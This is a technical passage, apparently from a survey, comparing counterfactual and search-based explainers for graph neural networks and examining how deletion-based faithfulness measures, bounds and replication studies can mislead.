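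**CF-GNNExplainer.** *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) allows only edge deletions. Like GNNExplainer, the method learns a mask for each graph, but it thresholds the mask during optimisation. At every step it sets weights of at least 0.5 to 1 and all others to 0, removes the edges with a zero, and runs the original model on the remaining graph. If the predicted class changes, that graph is a valid counterfactual, and the method keeps the counterfactual with the fewest deletions. Because the method has already run the model on the exact graph it returns, there is no gap between a soft mask and a hard explanation.

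A hard cut has no useful gradient, so CF-GNNExplainer computes the gradient with respect to the underlying soft weights. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}.$$

The first term pushes the model's prediction away from the original class and becomes zero once the class changes. The second term counts the deleted edges, so after a successful edit the loss only favours restoring edges. The optimisation starts with every edge in place and can end without finding a valid edit, in which case the method returns no explanation.

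CF-GNNExplainer recalculates a GCN's node degrees after each deletion, so it performs structural deletion. Lucic and colleagues designed the method for node classification. *CLEAR* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2022) applies it to whole graphs by giving it the entire graph in place of one node's neighbourhood.

**CF².** Tan and colleagues want explanations that are both sufficient and necessary. Their method learns a mask for edges and another for features, again separately for each graph. It minimises the size of both masks plus

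$$\lambda\,\big(\alpha L_f + (1-\alpha) L_c\big).$$

The factual term $L_f$ is zero if, with only the explanation kept, the original class's probability is at least 0.5 higher than that of any other class. The counterfactual term $L_c$ is zero if, with the explanation removed, the original class's probability is at least 0.5 lower than that of another class, so a change of class alone is not enough. With two classes, this means the original class has a probability of at least 0.75 in the first case and at most 0.25 in the second.

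In the 8-bond molecule example, explainer A's bonds gave a probability of 0.80 when kept and 0.40 when removed, so its $L_f$ is 0 and its $L_c$ is 0.3. Explainer B's bonds gave 0.55 when kept and 0.85 when removed, so its $L_f$ is 0.4 and its $L_c$ is 1.2. Tan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.6, which gives a combined loss of 0.12 for A and 0.72 for B.

CF² keeps the edges with weights above 0.5, so the user does not choose the size of the explanation directly. The size depends on $\lambda$, which Tan and colleagues set to 20 for NCI1 and 1,000 for a subset of Mutagenicity. Because CF² optimises soft masks and thresholds them only at the end, it can suffer the same loss as GNNExplainer. Kosan and colleagues used CF² as a purely factual explainer in their factual tests by setting $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the counterfactual term.

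**RCExplainer.** Bajaj and colleagues worry that a mask fitted to one graph will also fit that graph's noise. Like PGExplainer, RCExplainer trains a small network that scores an edge from the vectors of the two nodes it connects, but it derives its loss from the boundaries between the GNN's classes.

To find these boundaries, RCExplainer represents each graph by the vector that the GNN computes just before its final classification layers. If those layers use piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, flat boundaries divide the space of possible vectors into regions, and the GNN predicts the same class for every graph in a region. There are too many boundaries to list, so RCExplainer samples some at the positions of training graphs. It then combines them step by step into regions that contain many graphs of one class and as few as possible of any other.

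The scoring network learns from four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{opp}} + \beta\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{sparse}} + \mu\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{discrete}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}}$ is low when the explanation alone lies on the same side of every boundary of the region as the full graph. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{opp}}$ is low when the rest of the graph, without the explanation, lies on the other side of at least one boundary. The last two terms penalize large explanations and weights that are far from both 0 and 1. After training, RCExplainer removes the edges with scores above 0.5.

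Crossing a boundary does not guarantee a new prediction. The same class can occupy several regions, so the remaining graph may move from one region to another with the same label. Sharing boundaries among many graphs should make explanations less sensitive to noise, but crossing a boundary is a less direct target than the change in prediction that CF-GNNExplainer checks for at every step. RCExplainer also needs access to the GNN's internal vectors. As with CF², Kosan and colleagues turn it into a factual explainer by setting its balancing parameter, $\lambda$, to 1.

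*Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) points out that RCExplainer can only remove edges and cannot change features. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes RCExplainer's network as predicting whether an edge exists between two nodes, but Bajaj and colleagues fix the score at zero wherever the original graph has no edge, so the method cannot add edges.

**CLEAR.** Ma and colleagues allow much broader edits. CLEAR uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data into a short random code and to generate data from such codes. The encoder takes the graph and the desired class $y^*$. The decoder takes the code and the desired class, and returns a complete new graph $G^*$ with its own edges and node features. The loss is

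$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(G, G^*) + \alpha\,\ell(f(G^*), y^*)\big] + \mathrm{KL}.$$

The first term keeps the new graph's edges and features similar to the old one's, and the second pushes the prediction of the model $f$ towards the desired class. The KL term keeps the codes close to a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread CLEAR learns for each desired class. Different draws of the code give different counterfactuals for the same graph.

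According to *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), CLEAR can add edges, remove edges and change feature values. The ability to add edges matters when a prediction depends on something being absent. If a model classifies a compound as non-mutagenic because it has no nitro group, deleting bonds may never change the class, but adding some might.

This freedom also makes it hard to keep the edit small. The decoder gives every pair of nodes a probability, and the method then draws the edges at random from these probabilities. An average Mutagenicity molecule has 30 atoms and so 435 pairs, of which only 31 are bonded. If each of the other 404 pairs had a probability of 0.01, the draw would add about four new bonds, whether or not the atoms could form them.

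Ma and colleagues also want counterfactual edits to respect cause and effect. In their example, a research team's grant application fails, and a counterfactual might add collaborations between members. More collaboration would also change the team's culture, so a realistic edit should alter both. CLEAR gives the encoder an additional observed variable to help it capture such links without a causal diagram. Methods that only delete edges cannot represent this kind of change.

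### The methods side by side

The table's transductive and inductive labels come from Kosan and colleagues. They list SubgraphX as a method for graph classification only, but Yuan and colleagues also apply it to node classification, starting the search from the part of the graph that can affect the chosen node.

| Explainer | Search strategy | Objective | Type | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Gradient descent on a soft mask | Preserve the prediction with few edges and features | Transductive | Edge and feature weights, then a subgraph |
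| PGExplainer | Trained network that scores edges | Preserve the prediction with few edges | Inductive | Ranked edges |
| TAGExplainer | Sampling, with an explainer trained in two steps | Mutual information | Inductive | Edge scores |
| GEM | Autoencoder trained on estimated contributions | Causal contribution to the prediction | Inductive | Weighted edges of a subgraph |
| SubgraphX | Monte Carlo tree search | Highest Shapley value | Transductive | Connected set of nodes |
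| CF-GNNExplainer | Gradient descent, with a hard cut at every step | Change the class with the fewest deletions | Transductive | Edges to delete |
| CF² | Gradient descent on soft masks | Preserve the class when kept, change it when removed | Transductive | Edges and features |
| RCExplainer | Trained network that scores edges | Stay in the class's region when kept, leave it when removed | Inductive | Edges to delete |
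| CLEAR | Variational autoencoder | Reach the desired class with a similar graph | Inductive | New graph with its own edges and features |

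## What theory says about testing an explanation by deletion

GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and the other explainers search for different things, but researchers test nearly all of them by deletion. Getting from a change in the prediction to a claim about faithfulness requires four premises:

1. Removing an edge is one definite operation, so two researchers who remove the same edge run the same test.
2. The output changes if the removed edges mattered to the model, and stays the same if they did not.
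3. Different measures of the change agree on which explanations are good.
4. The model relied on a part of the graph and not on all of it.

If all four hold, an explanation that does well under deletion shows what the model used, but theoretical work has found problems with each. Some of this work concerns post-hoc explainers, and the rest concerns self-explaining GNNs, which select a subgraph as part of making a prediction. Results about self-explaining GNNs do not automatically apply to a post-hoc method like GNNExplainer.

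### Two meanings of removing an edge

The first premise fails because researchers can remove an edge by structural deletion or by message suppression, and the two can change a node's value in opposite directions. Suppose a node $v$ averages the messages 3, 6 and 9 from its neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$, so it receives 6. Removing the edges from $a$ and $b$ by structural deletion leaves $c$ as the only neighbour, so $v$ receives 9. Under message suppression, $v$ still has three neighbours, but $a$ and $b$ send nothing. The message from $c$ keeps its weight of one third, so $v$ receives 3.

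The effect is milder in a real GCN, which also counts the node itself and uses the degrees at both ends of an edge. If $c$ has no other neighbours, its message has a weight of 0.50 after structural deletion and 0.35 after suppression.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that structural deletion and suppression give identical outputs if the readout depends only on the final node vectors and every layer meets two conditions. First, the way the layer combines messages must "absorb zero", meaning that extra messages of zero change nothing. Second, the weight on each surviving message must not depend on which other edges exist. In the proof, both operations start from the same node features, so the first layer's messages are the same. Structural deletion combines the surviving messages with unchanged weights, and suppression combines the same messages plus zeros, which have no effect. The resulting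 node vectors are equal, and the argument repeats for the next layer.

GIN weights neighbours equally and meets both conditions. GCN and GATv2 fail the condition on weights. Mean aggregation fails to absorb zero, because a neighbour that contributes zero still counts in the denominator. Di Mauro and colleagues checked this on untrained models by trying every possible set of removals on a small graph. The gaps below are in the logit, the model's raw score for a class before conversion to a probability.

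| Layer | Absorbs zero | Weights independent of other edges | Largest gap in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Yes | Yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE with a sum | Yes | Yes | 0.000 |
| GCN | Yes | No | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | Yes | No | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE with a mean | No | Yes | 0.410 |

The two GraphSAGE models have the same weights and differ only in how they combine messages, so the mean alone accounts for the 0.410.

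For layers that sum weighted messages, there is also a formula for the gap at node $v$ after the first layer:

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u\ \text{surviving}} \big(c'_{uv} - c_{uv}\big)\,\psi_{uv}.$$

Here $\psi_{uv}$ is the message from $u$, $c_{uv}$ is its original weight and $c'_{uv}$ is its weight after structural deletion. The removed edges do not appear in the formula, so the gap comes entirely from the edges that remain. A large change in weights does not guarantee a large gap, because two surviving messages of 1 and −1 cancel out if their weights rise by the same amount.

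### Crossing the ranking with the removal

The ambiguity also affects how explainers build their explanations. CF-GNNExplainer uses structural deletion, whereas the version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, uses a soft form of suppression that scales messages after the weights are fixed. An explainer may therefore score well partly because the evaluator removes edges in the same way.

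To test this, Di Mauro and colleagues used edge Integrated Gradients, which gives each edge a gate that opens gradually from 0 to 1 and adds up the gradient of the output along the way. Placing the gate before the degree or attention calculation gives a structural ranking of the edges, and placing it on the finished message gives a suppression ranking. They tested both rankings under both kinds of removal. They scored each ranking by the area under its deletion curve, which here tracks the fall in the logit, so a larger area means that the top-ranked edges mattered more.

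They trained each dataset-architecture pair with ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. Nine GIN pairs served as controls, and on these the two removals gave results within 0.00001 of each other. Three pairs based on the Tox21 toxicity data had classifiers too poor to be worth explaining. That left 11 pairs, eight with GCN and three with GATv2.

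In 10 of the 11 pairs, the structural ranking did better relative to the suppression ranking when the test used structural deletion rather than suppression. In nine pairs, each ranking had the larger area when tested with its own kind of removal. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset and model | Lead of the structural ranking under structural deletion | Lead of the suppression ranking under suppression |
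|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 |
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 |
| REDDIT-B, GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |

On Synth-Dist, an artificial task about the distance between two planted patterns, the suppression ranking won under both removals, but by a much larger margin under its own. BA-2Motifs was the only pair without a clear interaction, and its estimated interaction changed with depth, from +0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed whole bonds instead of single arcs, BA-2Motifs showed a positive interaction too, and in all 11 pairs each ranking won under its own removal.

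The results also depend on which output is measured. Using the probability of the predicted class instead of the logit again produced 10 interactions, but one appeared on BA-2Motifs and the one on SPMotif, another artificial dataset, disappeared. Two studies that use the same model, explainer and removal method can still disagree because one reports logits and the other reports probabilities.

The evidence on GNNExplainer is less clear. Di Mauro and colleagues took the rankings from the PyTorch Geometric version and tested each under both removals. The logit results differed in 7 of the 11 pairs, but not always in the same direction. On Mutagenicity with a GCN, the area was larger by 0.209 under suppression, and on REDDIT-B it was larger by 0.598 under structural deletion. They also built a structural version of GNNExplainer, and each version beat the other under its own removal in only four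 pairs. Restarts on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings, so these four cases are weak evidence about GNNExplainer in general.

The right kind of removal depends on the question. Structural deletion shows what the model would predict for a molecule without a certain bond, while suppression tests whether the network used the message along that bond, with everything else in place. Structural deletion can produce molecules that could not exist, and suppression can put the network into internal states that never occurred in training. Benchmarks could avoid the ambiguity by using GIN, or measure it by reporting both removals. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting both where the question does not settle the choice, although their own side comparison with SubgraphX uses only structural deletion.

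Some models avoid the problem by design. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers hypergraphs, networks in which one edge can join more than two nodes. Its edge-prediction model is an exact sum of separate contributions, so the evaluation can subtract one without changing the others. When the task is to label nodes, however, the evaluation has to rescale the remaining neighbours' weights after a removal.

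### Bounds on how far the output can move

A mathematical guarantee on unfaithfulness would reduce the need for deletion tests. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, derived upper bounds for post-hoc explainers, mainly for node classification. They start with a node $u$ and make a set $K$ of slightly altered copies by adding noise to its features and rewiring a few of its edges. For each copy $u'$, they compare the model's class probabilities for the full neighbourhood, $f(G_{u'})$, with its probabilities after masking everything outside the explanation, $f(t(E_u, G_{u'}))$. The average distance between the two is the explanation's unfaithfulness, and their theorem limits it:

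$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{u' \in K} \big\lVert f(G_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, G_{u'})) \big\rVert_2 \;\le\; \gamma\,\frac{1+|K|}{|K|}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2.$$

$\Delta$ measures how much the explanation leaves out. For an explanation made of features, it is the part of the node's feature vector that the mask hides. For one made of edges, it is the change in what the node receives from its neighbours when the unselected edges are removed. Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor that depends on the size of the layer's weights and the steepness (Lipschitz constant) of its activation function. $\gamma$ is the product of these factors over all the model's layers.

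One step in the proof for feature explanations replaces a sum of lengths with the length of the sum, which is never larger, so the inequality runs the wrong way. This matters little when the noise is tiny, because the altered copies then have almost the same features.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. Two lists of probabilities are at most about 1.41 apart, so a bound above that holds for any explanation. If a network has three message-passing layers and a final layer, each of which can double a difference, $\gamma$ is 16. For a large set $K$, the bound is then uninformative once $\Delta$ exceeds 0.09.

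A low bound guarantees that an explanation is faithful in Agarwal and colleagues' sense, but a high bound is not evidence that an explanation is bad, because the bound depends on how much information the explanation drops, and the model may not have used that information. For example, if a neighbour has a large feature vector that the first layer multiplies by zero, leaving that neighbour out raises the bound without changing the prediction. Anyone with the model and the explanation can measure the unfaithfulness directly, so it is unclear when one would need the bound.

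Agarwal and colleagues call their bounds on unfaithfulness tight, meaning much closer to the measured values than a worst-case limit is. They tested nine methods, including two random baselines, on a graph of German credit customers, and none violated its bound. Ranking the methods by bound gave a similar order to ranking them by measured unfaithfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.72. This is reasonable evidence that the bounds are somewhat informative on one dataset.

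On most of the datasets, randomly chosen edges had the lowest unfaithfulness. On a graph of credit defaulters, GNNExplainer scored 0.021 and random edges scored 0.020. On a citation network, the scores were 0.430 and 0.431. Either GNNExplainer was no better than chance on these graphs or the measure could not detect its advantage. The credit graph suggests the second, because dropping three quarters of its edges at random hardly changed the predictions, which left little for any edge explainer to find.

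In *L2xGNN*, Serra and Niepert (2022) object to the rewiring itself. They note that researchers usually rewire by swapping the edges $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ for $(a,c)$ and $(b,d)$. An explanation of the original graph cannot contain the two new edges, so the mask removes them. The measure then compares the model's output for a graph with the new edges to its output for a graph without them. In a molecule, new bonds can make a chemically different compound, and a model should respond to that. The explanation would then score worse because of a difference that the test introduced.

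This objection is convincing for molecules but matters less on a large citation network, where rewiring one link changes little. Serra and Niepert's alternative is a self-explaining model that passes messages only along the edges it selects, which they call faithful by design. But the part that selects the edges still takes the whole graph as input, and Azzolin and colleagues later showed how much information from outside the selected edges can still affect the prediction in similar models.

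### Measures that disagree

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that the common faithfulness measures differ only in which changes to the graph they allow and how they measure the model's response. Robust Fidelity-, for example, is Fidelity- with random subsets of the edges outside the explanation deleted instead of all of them.

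Two measures that allow different changes to a graph can provably disagree about an explanation by as much as the scale permits. If the prediction stays the same under every change that one measure tests, the explanation gets that measure's best score. But if some other altered graph contains the explanation and gets a different prediction, a measure that tests only that graph will give the explanation the worst score. Such graphs are common. The proof applies to any GNN, so it covers post-hoc explanations too.

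It shows what can happen, but not how often. The experiments use three models that select a subgraph and classify from it (LECI, GSAT and CIGA), so they do not rank post-hoc explainers. On the artificial dataset Motif2, one version of the test replaced everything outside the selected subgraph with the corresponding part of another graph and deleted random edges, while the other only deleted edges. LECI scored 81 to GSAT's 78 on the first version and 82 to GSAT's 84 on the second. These gaps are about as large as the variation between random seeds. On CMNIST, a set of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the ranking was the same in both versions.

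A more practical result is that Fidelity+ can fail to penalize irrelevant edges in an explanation. If a one-layer GNN classifies node $u_1$ in a chain of nodes, $u_1$ to $u_n$, only the edge between $u_1$ and $u_2$ can affect the prediction. An explanation with just that edge is perfect, while one with every edge in the chain is useless. But deleting either one leaves $u_1$ with no neighbours, so both get the same Fidelity+. Robust Fidelity+ deletes each edge of the explanation with a fixed probability, but this does not help, because the chance of deleting the one relevant edge does not depend on how many others the explanation contains.

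Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of randomly chosen edges from the explanation. If that number is one and only one edge is relevant, the test always deletes the relevant edge when the explanation contains nothing else, but only a tenth of the time when the explanation also has nine superfluous edges. The number should be the same for the whole dataset. If it were 10% of each graph's edges, an explanation with two edges would lose one of them in a graph of 10 edges and both in a graph of 20. For GSAT on Motif2, enlarging the explanation from 30% to 90% of the graph raised Robust Fidelity+ from 18 to 21, whereas their measure fell from 54 to 34.

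Comparing explainers at equal sparsity, as Yuan and colleagues recommend, reduces this problem because each unnecessary edge then takes the place of one that might have mattered. This safeguard does not apply to methods that set their own explanation size, such as CF².

### When only the whole graph is faithful

An explanation is strictly faithful if changing any part of it affects the model's output and changing anything outside it does not. Azzolin and colleagues prove that this ideal is useless for an ordinary GNN that is injective, meaning that it gives different outputs for different inputs. Removing any edge that can reach the output changes the output at least slightly, so an explanation that omits such an edge is not strictly faithful. Therefore, whatever the model has learned, the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph for graph classification, or everything within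 L steps of the node for node classification, where L is the number of layers.

This result applies directly to post-hoc explainers, because the models they explain are ordinary GNNs. It contradicts the premise that the model relied on only part of the graph, at least if any influence counts as reliance. It also limits the result about padding, since an injective graph classifier has no completely irrelevant edges.

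An explanation that fails the strict test can still be useful. In the 8-bond molecule, explainer A's three bonds lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.80 but preserved the predicted class, and the proof does not cover measures that only check the class. Trained networks also may not be injective in practice, though GIN was designed to be. Strict faithfulness is therefore most clearly out of reach for GIN, even though it best avoids the ambiguity about removing edges.

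Faithfulness then becomes a matter of degree, and users must decide how large a drop in probability to accept for a smaller explanation. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that this depends on what the explanation is for. A bank that must justify loan decisions might need an explanation that holds under any change to the rest of the graph, while a developer looking for bugs could settle for one that holds under a few deletions.

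### Explanations that pass without explaining

In a self-explaining GNN, an extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph alone. The explanation may still be unfaithful. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the dataset. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) identify a much worse failure in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*.

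In their example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both unconnected to any other node. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The selected node's colour then encodes the answer, and the classifier only has to decode it. The model is always right, but the node it gives as an explanation is always irrelevant to whether blue nodes outnumber red ones.

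Several published designs, including GSAT, can provably reach the best possible accuracy while highlighting nodes that do not predict the label, whenever the same few kinds of node occur in every graph. Three models were also deliberately trained to do this. On MUTAG, GSAT learned to highlight atoms that do not predict the label and still classified 79.6% of the molecules correctly, compared with 80.6% under normal training.

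These models provide a rare collection of explanations known to be unfaithful, which Azzolin and colleagues used to test the measures. The table gives the percentage of these explanations that an auditor would reject with each measure, as a range over the three models. SST2P consists of sentences converted to graphs, and its planted explanations are punctuation marks.

| Measure | MUTAG | Red and blue nodes | SST2P |
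|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity- | 21–70 | 12–32 | 8–51 |
| Fidelity+ | 4–5 | 15–27 | 9–44 |
| Robust Fidelity- | 70–75 | 0–11 | 4–14 |
| Swapping the rest of the graph | 99 | 0–3 | 7–14 |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 94–97 | 48–49 | 49–62 |

Fidelity+ did worst on MUTAG. The auditor rejects an explanation if the predicted class stays the same after the explanation is removed, so a rejection rate of 5% means that the class changed for about 95% of the molecules. The usual interpretation is that these meaningless atoms were highly necessary. They were necessary in the sense that removing them disrupted the code between the extractor and the classifier, but they don't show what in the molecule led to the prediction.

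The last row is Azzolin and colleagues' own measure. It keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the rest of the graph, and records the largest change in the prediction. Suppose red nodes are in the majority and the explanation is the green node. Keeping only that node preserves the prediction, since zero red nodes and zero blue nodes count as a tie. Adding back the violet node and a few blue ones changes the prediction, so the measure can reject the explanation. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the tests in the table used 50 per graph. Using more raised the rejection rate to about 65%.

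The measure is deliberately strict and can reject a faithful explanation because one of the partial graphs was out of distribution. It also cannot detect when an explanation includes unnecessary parts of the graph. GSAT, trained normally on SST2P, returned entire graphs as explanations, and the measure rejected none of them.

Normal training can also produce meaningless explanations. Azzolin and colleagues trained the same designs without manipulation, but with settings that favoured small explanations. On MUTAG, the new measure rejected 65% of GSAT's explanations and 75% of those from another model, SMGNN. Both models tended to highlight single atoms with little connection to the class instead of functional groups. Part of the difficulty may be that some tasks, such as counting colours, have no small subgraph to find. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) pairs the GNN with a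 simple linear classifier that can handle counting rules, and faithfulness improved considerably on a dataset that needed such a rule.

None of these experiments involved GNNExplainer, SubgraphX or any other post-hoc method. The code works only because the extractor and the classifier learn it together, whereas a post-hoc explainer is applied to a model that is already trained. A weaker version of the problem is still possible, because GNNExplainer can select a fragment that the model assigns to the original class even if the model relied on something else when classifying the whole molecule. Fidelity- would not detect this error.

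## Comparisons by the methods' own authors, and attempts to replicate them

A paper that introduces an explainer nearly always includes a comparison that the new method wins. The researchers who run the comparison also choose the models, the rival methods and their settings, the size of the explanations and how to remove edges. Di Mauro and colleagues showed that this last choice alone can change which ranking looks better. SubgraphX, for example, had an unusually favourable evaluation, and other researchers have since repeated part of it.

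### The original evaluation of SubgraphX

In 2021, Yuan and colleagues tested SubgraphX on five datasets, none of which is a social network. MUTAG and BBBP contain molecules, with those in BBBP labeled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain. Graph-SST2 consists of sentences converted to graphs. BA-2Motifs and BA-Shape are artificial, and BA-Shape is a single graph of 700 nodes used for node classification.

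Yuan and colleagues trained a GCN and a GIN on MUTAG and one model on each of the other datasets, for six experiments in total. They compared SubgraphX with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and a simpler version of SubgraphX without Shapley values. They could not control the size of every explanation exactly, so they compared Fidelity+ at similar levels of sparsity. SubgraphX scored highest in five experiments, and PGExplainer was slightly ahead on BA-Shape.

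On 50 BBBP molecules with 25 atoms on average, SubgraphX had a Fidelity+ of 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer, but it was also the slowest of the three per molecule. Yuan and colleagues call this "300% higher", but 0.55 is about three times 0.18, or about 200% higher. Random explanations scored 0.12 on BBBP in their earlier survey, so GNNExplainer and PGExplainer may have been only a little better than chance.

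The 0.55 score depends on the size of the explanations. In a separate test of pruning strategies, again on 50 BBBP molecules with the same average size, SubgraphX scored 0.66 with explanations of up to 14 atoms, more than half of an average molecule.

Three features of the test also favoured SubgraphX:

- Fidelity+ tests removal, which SubgraphX's Shapley value takes into account, whereas all three rivals only try to preserve the prediction. A rival could do well at that and still score badly, like explainer B in the 8-bond example.
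- The test removed atoms by setting their features to zero, as SubgraphX does during its search. Judging by Bajaj and colleagues' results with blocked messages, this probably raised its score.
- The test worked on atoms, so Yuan and colleagues had to convert the edges chosen by GNNExplainer and PGExplainer into the atoms at their ends. Three separate bonds use up six atoms. With the same six atoms, SubgraphX can cover an entire benzene ring.

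A threefold gap is large, and it may well survive a more neutral test, but this experiment can't tell how much of it would.

Comparisons between versions of SubgraphX are more reliable, because the model, the search and the removal method stay the same. One version sampled coalitions from all the other atoms instead of only those within three steps, and it scored 0.53. Limiting the sampling to three steps therefore doesn't seem to reduce fidelity.

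### Replications of SubgraphX and PGExplainer

In 2023, Mahlau, Berg and Kayser, in *[Re] On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, reimplemented SubgraphX in PyTorch and repeated some of the experiments on a smaller scale. On MUTAG, SubgraphX again explained the model better than GNNExplainer did, and it took at most ten times as long, the limit they had set in advance.

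They also tested on the Karate Club graph, a social network of friendships among 34 members of a university club, and SubgraphX beat GNNExplainer there too. This is encouraging but weak evidence about social graphs in general, because it is one graph with less than a tenth as many nodes as the average REDDIT-B discussion.

The SubgraphX settings that mattered most were the number of tree-search iterations and the number of coalitions sampled for each Shapley value. Raising either improved the explanations but lengthened the run. How strong SubgraphX is as a baseline therefore depends on the settings chosen by whoever runs the comparison.

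Mahlau and colleagues then significantly improved SubgraphX's fidelity and also shortened its running time by starting the search from a greedy solution and using fidelity as the search score. The gain in fidelity is unsurprising, because the new search maximised the quantity that the test measured. It also shows that the Shapley value, despite its axiomatic basis, is not the best search target for a high fidelity score.

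The replication of PGExplainer by Holdijk and colleagues is harder to interpret because, according to the notes that accompany PGExplainer's code, it used different GCN models. Any difference from the original results could therefore come from the GCNs and not from PGExplainer.

### A newer search method against SubgraphX

*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) uses SubgraphX as its main baseline because both methods use Monte Carlo tree search. The new method starts small and adds nodes, whereas SubgraphX starts from the whole graph and prunes. The new method maximises a weighted sum of fidelity, stability and "interpretability", which is high when the explanation contains familiar patterns typical of the predicted class. Users can set the weights, and fidelity receives 83% of the total weight by default.

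Their fidelity score combines removal and preservation in a harmonic mean. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$F = \frac{2ab}{a+b}, \qquad a = |p(G) - p(G \setminus S)|, \qquad b = 1 - |p(G) - p(S)|.$$

In the 8-bond example, explainer A has $a = 0.50$ and $b = 0.90$, so it scores 0.64. Explainer B has $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.65$ and scores 0.09, because a harmonic mean is low when either part is low. This score is a better summary than Fidelity+ alone, but the absolute value in $a$ is a mistake, or at least a risk. If deleting an explanation raised the probability from 0.60 to 0.90, $a$ would be 0.30, the same as if the probability had fallen to 0.30.

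Verma and colleagues allowed explanations of up to 6, 8, 10 or 12 edges and tested two variants of their method, which measure graph similarity differently. They counted a lead as real only if it exceeded three times the combined variation between random seeds.

| Dataset | Higher fidelity | Clear of the noise? |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | New method at every size | Yes from 8 edges; at 6 edges for one variant only |
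| PROTEINS | New method at every size | No |
| BA-2Motifs | SubgraphX at 6 and 8 edges, new method at 10 and 12 | Yes |
| BAMultiShapes | SubgraphX at every size | Yes |

BAMultiShapes is an artificial dataset built from small planted shapes. On MUTAG, SubgraphX led only on interpretability, which it does not try to optimise.

SubgraphX's wins are more convincing than its losses. The new method optimises the same fidelity score that the test reports, and SubgraphX does not, so the comparison should have favoured the new method everywhere. Poor tuning of SubgraphX can't explain its wins, but it could explain part of its loss on MUTAG, because SubgraphX ran with its default 20 iterations, and more iterations helped it in the replication by Mahlau and colleagues.

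SubgraphX's decline on BA-2Motifs, from 0.8 at 6 edges to 0.6 at 12, is probably due to the size of the two patterns that determine the class. Each has only five nodes, so 12 edges leave room for irrelevant ones. Verma and colleagues suggest that SubgraphX's pruning leaves these extra edges in place, while their search can return an explanation smaller than the limit. If so, the two methods were not compared on explanations of equal size.

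Unlike SubgraphX, the new method also received a library of patterns for each dataset and statistics on how often each pattern occurs in each class. To check whether this explained the lead on MUTAG, Verma and colleagues set the weight on interpretability to zero, which removes the library from the search. Fidelity at 12 edges changed by less than 0.01, within the variation between seeds. This rules out the most obvious unfair advantage, and few papers in this field run such a check.

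GNNExplainer and PGExplainer did much worse. On BA-2Motifs with 6 edges, they scored 0.08 and 0.18, while SubgraphX scored 0.8. Both search methods return connected subgraphs, but the edges that these two mask-based methods rank highest need not be connected. Verma and colleagues warn that this difference lowers the mask-based methods' scores, and that the results are not a general ranking.

### When the explanations differ in size

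*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* introduced SeeExplainer in July 2026. SeeExplainer divides a graph into clusters around its best-connected nodes, then deletes each cluster, and each edge between clusters, to measure how far the model's score falls. It keeps every piece whose deletion lowers the score more than deleting a single edge does on average. This is meant to capture edges that matter much more together than separately, as the bonds of a nitro group may.

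The comparison covers ten datasets, each with a GIN and a GCN. The table gives Fidelity+ minus Fidelity-, averaged over sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.9. SeeExplainer came first in all 20 cases, but the comparison doesn't include SubgraphX. The strongest rival overall was Eig-Search, which selects important edges and builds a subgraph from them.

| Dataset | Model | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | Eig-Search | SeeExplainer |
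|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | GIN | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| MUTAG | GCN | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Mutagenicity | GIN | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Mutagenicity | GCN | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| PROTEINS | GIN | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| PROTEINS | GCN | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| IMDB-B | GIN | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| IMDB-B | GCN | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

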